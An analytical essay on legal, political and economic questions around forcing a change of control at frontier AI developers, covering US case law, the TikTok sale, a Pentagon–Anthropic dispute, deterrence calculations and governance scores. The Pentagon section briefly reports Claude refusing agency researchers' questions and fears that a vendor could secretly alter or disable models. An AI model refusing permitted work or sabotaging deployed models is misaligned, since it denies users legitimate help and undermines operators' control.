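A regulator with good evidence that a founder hid a training run might still lack the legal power to take away the founder's control. The legal objection to a forced change of control is that the US Constitution limits seizures of property, punishment without trial and retaliation for speech. A careful statute could comply with most of these limits. The political objection is that whoever runs the government would use the power to reward allies and punish critics, and careful drafting does less to prevent that.

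### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The shareholders kept their shares, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this. Two statutes let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions and called one statute's procedure too cumbersome for the emergency.

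A president who ordered Musk or Zuckerberg to hand over an AI developer would probably lose in court for the same reason. One of those two statutes, the Defense Production Act, gave the president the power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A separate law lets the president unwind a purchase on national security grounds, but only if the buyer is foreign.

### When the hearing can come afterwards

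The government must normally give people notice and a chance to answer before it takes their property. Courts have relaxed this rule for banks. In 1946 a federal regulator put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without a hearing, alleging among other things that its managers were unfit. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), calling it drastic but accepting that a bank could lose its depositors' confidence during an investigation. The association could have its hearing afterwards.

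The FDIC suspended James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted that delay, partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

An AI regulator could cite both cases, but it would have less reason to hurry than a bank regulator. A takeover may be the only way to stop a bank run, whereas an AI regulator can order the developer to switch off a dangerous model, and then hold a hearing before it suspends anyone's votes. Acting first is easier to justify if the controller might use the delay to destroy evidence or move model weights abroad. Even then, *Mallen* suggests that a statute would be safer if a judge had to approve the suspension.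 The British regulator in the Fenwick AI example could freeze the founder's votes without a judge's approval.

Owners keep the right to respond even when the government cites national security. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Ralls should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before the order.

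### Whether the state has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but bank owners have had little success claiming it. Regulators closed New York's Golden Pacific National Bank in 1985 after a run by depositors, and a federal appeals court denied its parent company compensation in 1994. The court reasoned that anyone who owns a bank knows regulators can take over if it becomes insolvent, so the parent had never had a right to keep them out.

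The founders of the AI companies entered an industry without licences, so they could argue that they never accepted the risk of losing control as a condition of doing business. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) suggests how a court might respond. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected that the government was using and disclosing research it had submitted to get its products registered. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had no claim over research it submitted after the law made clear that this could happen, but could have one over research it submitted while the law promised confidentiality. By that reasoning, a founder who kept running a developer after Congress passed a licensing law with such a condition would have a weaker claim than one who lost control the day it passed.

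*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is better for founders. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued that they had chosen to be in the raisin business. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special privilege that the government can grant on condition that growers give up part of their crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins are "a healthy snack" and not dangerous pesticides. An AI regulator would have to persuade a judge that frontier models are more like dangerous pesticides than like raisins.

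The rescue of the insurer AIG shows how much the price of taking control depends on the company's condition. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In return the government got a 79.9% stake, and AIG's chief executive lost his job. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former head Maurice Greenberg, sued for about $40 billion. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had the power to lend but not to demand shares in exchange. He still awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and left its shareholders with nothing. In 2017 an appeals court threw out his finding that the Federal Reserve had acted illegally, because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had accepted the terms and declined to sue.

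Most frontier developers are worth a great deal, so their controllers could prove a large loss. A founder whose votes a court cancelled could also argue that the loss was personal rather than the company's. But if a developer's board agreed to hand over control, as AIG's did, there might be nobody left with the right to challenge the transfer, including other shareholders.

### Laws aimed at one company

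The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. Congress once cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom a committee had accused of subversion, and in 1946 the Supreme Court struck down the law.

Companies have used the same rule. After a leak shut a nuclear reactor at Indian Point in 2000, New York's legislature decided that the reactor's owner, Consolidated Edison, had been careless and passed a law barring it from charging customers for the outage. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002. Congress would run into the same problem if it passed an act requiring Musk to sell xAI because xAI had broken its safety framework. Congress could more safely authorise courts to order a sale by any developer that commits a defined breach in future, even if only five companies were large enough for the law to cover.

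### TikTok, from 2020 to 2026

Congress named one company when it forced the sale of TikTok, and the courts upheld the law. TikTok had more than 170 million American users, and its owner, ByteDance, has operations in China and must obey Chinese intelligence law.

Trump had first tried to act without new legislation. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), he used an emergency economic powers act in August 2020 to ban certain transactions with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the ban because it exceeded his authority under the act. He also ordered ByteDance to sell. The Biden administration then spent two years negotiating a security agreement that would have avoided a sale, but officials decided that ByteDance's proposal left too much risk.

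The statute Congress passed in April 2024 made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. A sale counted only if the president determined that it ended Chinese control and prevented any further cooperation over the recommendation algorithm. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified progress to Congress. An app store that ignored the ban could owe $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for 170 million users.

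TikTok challenged the law on several grounds, including attainder, takings and free speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected all of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Supreme Court took up only the speech claim and upheld the law unanimously, two days before the deadline.

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *TikTok v. Garland* would help a neutral rule about who may control an AI developer. The justices observed that TikTok had not found any case in which the Court treated regulation of corporate control as direct regulation of speech, and they hesitated to create one. They assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, because an effective ban would burden users. They then applied the milder test for laws that do not target content, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden much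 more speech than necessary. The law passed because it served to keep Americans' data from China. But the Court emphasised the "inherent narrowness" of its holding.

TikTok went offline that weekend and returned almost immediately, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Trump took office on 20 January and issued five orders over the year telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law, without making the certification that an extension required. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores after the department promised not to seek penalties against them.

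The transfer closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake that the statute treats as foreign control, and licensed its algorithm to the new company.

Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. That may not have decided the outcome, since Oracle already stored TikTok's American data and was an obvious buyer. But Trump had the power to approve or reject any sale, and every company involved needed him to keep holding off on enforcing the law while he negotiated.

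### A security risk or a punishment

ByteDance had to sell TikTok because of what China might make it do, and nobody had to prove that the company had broken a rule. A forced change of control for breach would depend on what a controller had already done. Courts tend to defer to the government's predictions about foreign threats, but they expect to decide for themselves whether someone broke a rule.

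Punishments must also be proportionate. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court would not let the government confiscate $357,144 from a man whose crime was failing to report that he was taking it out of the country. A founder who faced losing billions of dollars in shares over one release would cite that case. But the state doesn't normally owe compensation for property it lawfully takes as a penalty.

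A legislature can avoid most of the rules on punishment if it designs the sanction to protect the public from an unsuitable controller and pays the founder for the shares, as British financial law does. If it also wants the founder to lose the value of the shares, it needs stronger proof and a more serious breach. The TikTok ruling gives only modest support to either version, because no foreign adversary controls any of the five American developers.

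### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the federal government used a security power against Anthropic, a frontier developer, after a public dispute with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

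On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. No American company had received such a designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

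Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon argued that such a supplier might secretly alter its models or disable them during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the government's position, arguing that the military cannot build its plans around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also said that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

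Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive. The government then had to show that it would have acted anyway. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close here".

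Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, since the government had shown no urgency. But Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, so *Youngstown* may offer little protection when a president cuts off a company's business without seizing it.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's second designation, made under a different statute, by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

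| | First designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad intent needed? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge disagreed |
| Motive the court found | Retaliation for public criticism | A refused contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Upheld |

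The two courts had largely the same facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because of national security. The court relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had given that sort of evidence little weight, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

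Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

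The Pentagon never tried to replace Anthropic's directors or take its shares, so the dispute is evidence about how officials behave, not about this sanction. The refused term clearly mattered, and the military may choose its suppliers. But the appeals court's finding about motive is hard to reconcile with a memorandum containing complaints about the press.

The dispute is also awkward for supporters of a fitness test, because Anthropic got into trouble for keeping a safety restriction. Officials who saw that restriction as disloyalty could also treat it as proof of unfitness. A law meant to remove controllers who break safety commitments might then threaten those who keep them.

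### Approval without written rules

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, thinks the government already runs an informal licensing system. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that the programme was voluntary in name only. He points to the June export controls on Anthropic's models and to the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI initially limited to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

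He complains mainly that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He expected the officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. He doubted that they could write a good one soon, because few of them had worked on frontier AI. The government had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, but senior officials fired him within days.

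Ball joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and disclosed that he was about to work for OpenAI. He was also describing a few weeks in June, and the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models soon afterwards. But his argument shouldn't be dismissed as an industry complaint about regulation, because he accepts that the risks are serious and he worked on AI policy in Trump's White House.

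The lack of a standard matters more because delay is expensive. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. An official who can hold up a release without citing a rule could therefore ask for a lot in return. Ball does not allege that anyone has asked a company to change its leadership, but an official could use the same leverage to do so.

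One proposal would turn the developers' published safety frameworks into federal requirements and have government-licensed private auditors check that companies follow them. The largest laboratories might need a certificate to operate. A regulator would then have definite rules to enforce, though at first the companies would have written most of them.

### Four safeguards

Supporters of a forced change of control can reply that a court would decide, that the law would define beforehand what counts as a breach, that the owner would receive the proceeds from the sale, and that no official would choose the buyer.

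If a judge had to approve the order before it took effect, a president could not remove a founder with a social media post. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic within a month of Trump's announcement, but by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. Prior approval would offer less protection if the court asked only whether an official was reasonable, because it would then approve many orders that it would reject if it had to find the facts itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". A statute could help by sending every case to one court and making the regulator prove the breach there.

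The Pentagon dispute is good evidence for defining the breach narrowly. Anthropic won under the statute that required an adversary and lost under the one that covered any person. A law limited to violations of a written safety order would not let an official remove a controller for refusing a contract, but the official could still choose whom to pursue. Every large developer will probably break some rule eventually, and a regulator could prosecute a critic's breach while ignoring an ally's. Courts rarely accept selective prosecution as a defence, since the defendant must show that the government let others off for the same conduct. Annual audits of every developer, like those Illinois will require, would at least make it possible to compare how the government treated similar breaches.

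Paying the owner removes most of the compensation claim and some of the temptation to seize a company for its value. But payment does not protect a controller whom the government wants to silence, and the money would come from a buyer rather than the government. A sale against a deadline can also fetch a low price. For example, Vice President JD Vance valued TikTok's American business at about $14 billion, far below many outside estimates. Anthropic's trustees would receive nothing because they own no shares.

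The promise that no official will choose the buyer is the hardest to keep. A regulator has to vet buyers, or the company could end up with a worse owner, and so few buyers can afford a frontier developer that rejecting one or two might decide who gets the company. The law required the president to approve TikTok's buyers. A court could run the auction instead and require written reasons for each rejection, which would make favouritism easier to detect.

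None of these safeguards applies to a threat that never reaches a judge. AIG's board accepted the government's terms within hours, and Anthropic negotiated over the June export controls instead of suing. A regulator who can seek a founder's removal could mention that power in a private meeting, and the founder might give way on something unrelated to safety. Congress could require a judge to approve any settlement that changes control, after publication and public comment, as it has for federal antitrust settlements since 1974. That would make a change of control public, but not a concession such as dropping a usage restriction or keeping silent about a policy.

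Supporters can fairly point out that a hostile administration already has plenty of leverage, such as the procurement laws the Pentagon used and the export rules the Commerce Department used. But Judge Lin could end Hegseth's ban with an order, and Anthropic still had the same owners and directors. If the government had forced a sale in February, the buyer would have had six months before her ruling to replace the board, merge the staff and retrain the models.

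## Whether the threat of losing control would make developers safer

The political risks of a power to force a change of control are worth accepting only if the power would make developers safer. The threat of losing control might persuade controllers to keep their safety commitments. Removing a controller who broke them could also help, but only if the replacement would run the developer differently.

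### When a breach pays

A controller who weighs gains against losses will avoid a breach if the chance of a sanction, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the gain. In the first example, the founder of a dual-class company owns 10% of the equity and casts 52.6% of the votes. Suppose the company is worth $200 billion (a billion shares at $200 each) and has a yearly turnover of $20 billion. It can earn an extra $2 billion in profit by releasing a model before finishing the tests its safety framework requires. The founder's share of that profit is $200 million.

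The first sanction below is the highest fine for a repeated violation in New York and Illinois, and the second is the European maximum. The third is based on the assumption that the founder would not give up control for less than $5 billion.

| Sanction | Cost to the founder | Chance of the sanction needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million fine | $300,000 | None is high enough |
| Fine of 3% of turnover ($600 million) | $60 million | None is high enough |
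| Loss of control | $5 billion | 4% |

Shareholders bear a fine in the same proportions as they share the profit, so whether a fine deters doesn't depend on the size of the founder's stake. Even if it were certain to be imposed, a fine would have to exceed $2 billion, or 10% of turnover, to deter a breach. If regulators caught only half of all breaches, it would have to exceed $4 billion.

Loss of control works differently because the founder bears the whole loss but receives only a tenth of the profit from the breach. If the founder owns a fraction f of the company, the breach earns the company G, and control is worth V to the founder, then the threat deters the founder when the chance of losing control is greater than fG ÷ V. Here the founder's share of the profit is $200 million and control is worth $5 billion, so the threshold is 4%.

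This calculation leaves out motives other than profit. If being first to release the model were worth another $1 billion to the founder in prestige, the chance of losing control would have to exceed 24% to deter the breach. Some founders may believe that only the first company to build a far more capable model will matter. They might then see control of the runner-up as nearly worthless and risk losing control.

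### What control is worth to a founder

The $5 billion is an assumption. The true figure cannot be inferred from the share price, because that price reflects what an ordinary shareholder expects to receive. A controller also chooses the strategy, keeps the top job, can steer business to other companies they own, and decides what the technology is for.

Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2004) tried to measure part of this by studying 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries during the 1990s. They compared the price per share that buyers paid with the market price just after the announcement. On average, control was worth 14% of the value of a company's equity, but in the United States it was worth only about 1%. For the company in the example, control would be worth $28 billion at the average figure, and the chance of losing it would have to exceed 0.7%. At the US figure, control would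 be worth $2 billion, and the chance would have to exceed 10%.

The method counts only the benefits that a buyer would pay for, so it probably understates how much a founder with strong views about AI values control. In January 2024, for example, Musk said that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of its votes. He already had a large financial stake in the company, but he also wanted influence over it.

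### Managers who already face dismissal

Ordinary managers face a similar threat, which is losing their jobs for misconduct. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) traced all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs.

The chance of being caught is much lower. Dyck, Adair Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year. They based these estimates on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors, who examined the books afresh.

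Multiplying the two figures gives a dishonest manager roughly a 31% chance of losing the job, well above the 4% in the example, yet fraud remains common. The threat may still deter many managers, but researchers can't identify them because they never commit fraud. Those who do commit it presumably expect to get away with it, or start with small lies that lead to bigger ones. AI founders might misjudge the odds in the same way.

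Karpoff and his co-authors also found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs at companies with better governance. A founder who holds most of the votes is therefore the least likely to be removed in the ordinary way. Perhaps the best argument for a forced change of control as a deterrent is that it would expose the people in control to the risk of removal that their employees already face.

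### Sanctions too severe to use

A threat deters only if the controller believes that someone will carry it out. Arthur Andersen, which employed about 28,000 people in the United States, collapsed after federal prosecutors charged it with obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. After the collapse, prosecutors became more willing to settle with large companies. In 2012 HSBC admitted failures that had let drug traffickers launder money through the bank, but avoided prosecution by paying $1.9 billion. A few months later Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute because of the possible damage to the economy.

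Suppose a regulator detects half of all breaches at the company in the example. If a judge would remove the founder in only one detected case in 20, the chance of losing control is 2.5%, below the 4% needed to deter a breach. Now suppose the law instead allows a $6 billion fine, and judges impose it in four detected cases out of five. The chance of the fine is 40%, above the one-third needed to deter a breach. The fine costs the founder only $600 million, far less than the loss of control, but it deters better because judges are more willing to impose it.

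A severe penalty also gives a founder who has already broken a commitment more reason to hide it. If reporting the breach brought a one-in-ten chance of losing control, the expected cost of reporting it would be $500 million. A legislature could reduce this problem by fining developers for breaches they report promptly and reserving removal for controllers who conceal a breach or defy an order.

### Coffee's equity fine

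John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, proposed a sanction between a fine and removal for corporate crime in general in his 1981 article *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*. He worried about a "deterrence trap", in which the fine needed to deter a crime is larger than the company can pay. If regulators caught only one breach in 20 at the company in the example, a fine would have to exceed $40 billion, twice its yearly turnover. To pay it, the company might have to dismiss staff who had nothing to do with the breach.

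Coffee's solution was an equity fine, which a convicted company would pay in newly issued shares. The shares would go to a public crime victims' fund, which could sell them. The company would keep its cash, and its shareholders would bear the cost.

In the example, a court could order the company to issue 250 million new one-vote shares to the fund. If the company were still worth $200 billion, each of its 1.25 billion shares would be worth $160, and the fund's block $40 billion. The founder's 100 million shares would fall from 10% to 8% of the equity, and from $20 billion to $16 billion in value. The founder would still have 1 billion votes, but the total would rise from 1.9 billion to 2.15 billion. The founder's voting power would therefore fall from 52.6% to 46.5%, so the fine itself could end the founder's control.

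Issuing more than 100 million shares would end the founder's majority, but a founder with 46.5% of the votes would still be hard to defeat. The other shareholders would have 1.15 billion votes, and at least 87% of those would have to go against the founder. If the other shareholders cast only 80% of their votes, all against the founder, the company would have to issue more than 350 million new shares, over a quarter of the enlarged share count, for them to win.

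Coffee mainly hoped to frighten managers at companies without a controlling shareholder. The managers' own stock would lose value, and the fund's large block of shares would make a hostile takeover easier. The idea of using the fine to take away a founder's majority is an inference from his proposal.

The effect of an equity fine on real developers would be arbitrary. Page and Brin together hold only slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, so new shares worth a few per cent of the company would end their majority. Meta would have to issue roughly 45% more shares to end Zuckerberg's majority. Anthropic's founders would lose money but not control, because new shares would not dilute their Class F share. OpenAI's Foundation would also keep its right to appoint directors.

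A legislature would also have to stop the founder from restoring the old balance of votes with new ten-vote shares. It would need a rule for the fund too, because a public body holding $40 billion of a developer's stock would lose money if the state punished the developer again. Requiring the fund to sell within a year or two would solve most of that problem.

### Guardians who defeat their own mission

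Once a controller has gone, safety depends on who takes over. The new controller could be a mission guardian, who is supposed to put safety before profit, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can be worse than useless. Critics usually say that guardians do too little, because they eventually give in to investors, suppliers and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them, and a company cannot easily reward them for good work because "benefiting humanity" is too open-ended to measure. Guardians may therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

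The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and for protecting the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. For about 20 years the two sides kept their disputes private.

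In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. The company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Israeli law did not allow him to stop selling only in the disputed areas. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period, though it had also published disappointing results around the same time.

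Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the disputed areas. As a result of the directors' actions, he owned rights that he had previously held under a licence that was about to expire. The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands, and the new parent company imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors.

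Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI, where most of the directors left after the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman in 2023. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if people with money at stake had chosen the directors.

This is very little evidence. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with such guardians, and only two of these, one of them an ice cream company, had guardians whom investors could not remove. They accept that the directors may have had motives other than the mission, and say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

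The same facts support a different explanation, that the guardians had too little power. Ben & Jerry's directors could object to a licence, but Unilever ran the company and could give the licensee what he wanted. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make the staff work for anyone else. If this explanation is right, a court that installed new guardians would have to give them more power than board seats alone provide.

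Fried and Reiter also warn that guardians at one or two developers would do little for society, because competitors would take up whatever profitable projects the guardians abandoned. The same would be true of a forced change of control at a single developer. A credible threat against every developer would avoid this problem, at least within one country.

### Drift under any controller

Another argument is that who controls a developer may matter less than the pressure on whoever is in control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes the phrase "amoral drift" from Zingales and fellow economist Oliver Hart, who used it to describe the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments.

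Hart and Zingales describe a bidder who offers a high price for a company with commitments to act responsibly, planning to raise its profits by dropping them. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who care about the commitments sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and drop the commitments first. Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can protect a company with dual-class shares or a foundation-style board. A court that converted a founder's shares to one vote each would remove the dual-class protection.

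OpenAI was private in 2023, so no hostile bidder could buy it from scattered shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that private AI companies drift because of "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own part of the company and can cripple it by leaving. AI startups lack the cash to compete for scarce researchers, so they pay them partly in shares. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so its employees had a great deal to lose when the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, its investor and supplier of computing power, also had a large stake in its growth. On this view, a new board would soon face demands from the same employees and suppliers.

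The chapter describes its account of OpenAI's crisis as partly speculative. What different developers have done since is better evidence for drift. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. They did so despite having different kinds of controller, and some cited what their competitors were doing.

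Threatening only the controller puts no direct pressure on any staff or suppliers who push a developer towards a breach. An equity fine would penalise those who own shares. For example, an employee with $5 million of shares would lose $1 million under the 250-million-share fine. The chapter suggests paying employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals, but concedes that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers may appear only years after employees receive their shares.

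### Founders, polluters and bank managers

Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether founders behave worse than other controllers. Two studies of accounting misconduct suggest that they do. Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney (1996) found that 92 companies the SEC had accused of manipulating their earnings were more likely to have a founder as chief executive than similar companies it had not accused. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha (2005) compared 159 American companies that had corrected their published earnings with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. They found that corrections were more likely where the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

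Agrawal and Chadha also found that a more independent board made no difference, but an independent director with financial expertise did. A court that replaced a founder's allies with respectable outsiders might therefore achieve little unless some of them understood AI.

Dechun Wang (2006) found the opposite in S&P 500 companies, where greater ownership by founding families was associated with more reliable earnings. These families did not necessarily run the companies, which may explain part of the difference.

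Pollution is a closer parallel to AI safety than accounting is, because the harm falls on outsiders. Pascual Berrone and colleagues (2010) studied 194 American companies that had to report their toxic emissions and found that family-controlled ones polluted less, especially when their plants were concentrated near home. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) compared the greenhouse gas emissions of listed and private companies from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to incur environmental penalties, but those owned by private equity did no better than listed companies. This fits the idea that pressure from investors leads to drift.

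None of these studies covers what happened after a court replaced a controller. The closest evidence comes from banks, where regulators and boards often remove managers. Klaus Schaeck and colleagues (2012) studied executive departures from American banks that were unlikely to receive a government rescue. Risky and loss-making banks were more likely to dismiss executives, but the researchers found only limited evidence that performance improved afterwards. Wells Fargo changed its chief executive in 2016 and again in 2019 but did not satisfy the Federal Reserve until 2025. These examples concern managers rather than controllers, and banks that dismiss managers are usually in trouble already, so it is hard to know how they would have done without the dismissals.

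### Safety scores and types of controller

Only outside assessments of safety practices compare frontier developers directly. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written safety frameworks and separately scored their risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them. The AI Safety Index averages seven experts' grades across six areas of safety.

| Company | Who can choose most of the board | Framework score | Risk governance score | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 |
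|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission guardian | 34% | 49% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Mission guardian | 33% | 35% | 2.28 |
| Google | Founders | 20% | 11% | 2.01 |
| Meta | Founder | 21% | 15% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Founder | 16% | 16% | 0.65 |
| Microsoft | Scattered shareholders | 18% | 24% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Scattered shareholders | 18% | 22% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | Scattered shareholders | 16% | 23% | Not graded |

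The companies with mission guardians have the highest scores in every column. Founder control makes little difference to the overall framework score, which averages 19% at the three founder-controlled companies and 17% at the three with scattered shareholders. In risk governance, however, the founder-controlled companies average 14% and those with scattered shareholders 23%. Perhaps founders with secure control see less need to write down who can overrule them.

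These scores are weak evidence that installing a guardian makes a developer safer. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they created the Trust, so that concern may explain both the Trust and its scores. The sample is also very small. Even if guardians had no effect, the two companies with them would take the top two places among the five leading American developers one time in ten by chance.

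The measures have problems too. One of the AI Safety Index's indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit, so a company with a guardian gets some credit for having one. The index's framework indicators also came from SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, so the two assessments partly repeat each other. Stelling and colleagues used the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

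A developer's score can also change a lot under the same controller. Between the winter and summer editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although Zuckerberg and Musk remained in charge. Part of xAI's fall may reflect poorer disclosure, because for the first time it did not return the institute's survey.

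## Who would take over, and whether the developer would survive

A new controller can make a developer safer only if enough of its researchers, chips and customers stay. If they move to a competitor, the court will have changed control of a company with little left in it, and the dangerous work will continue elsewhere. OpenAI came close to this kind of exodus in November 2023.

### Five days at OpenAI

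OpenAI's nonprofit then had six directors, including Altman and Brockman. On Friday 17 November the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed both men from the board. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned from the company that evening.

By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back.

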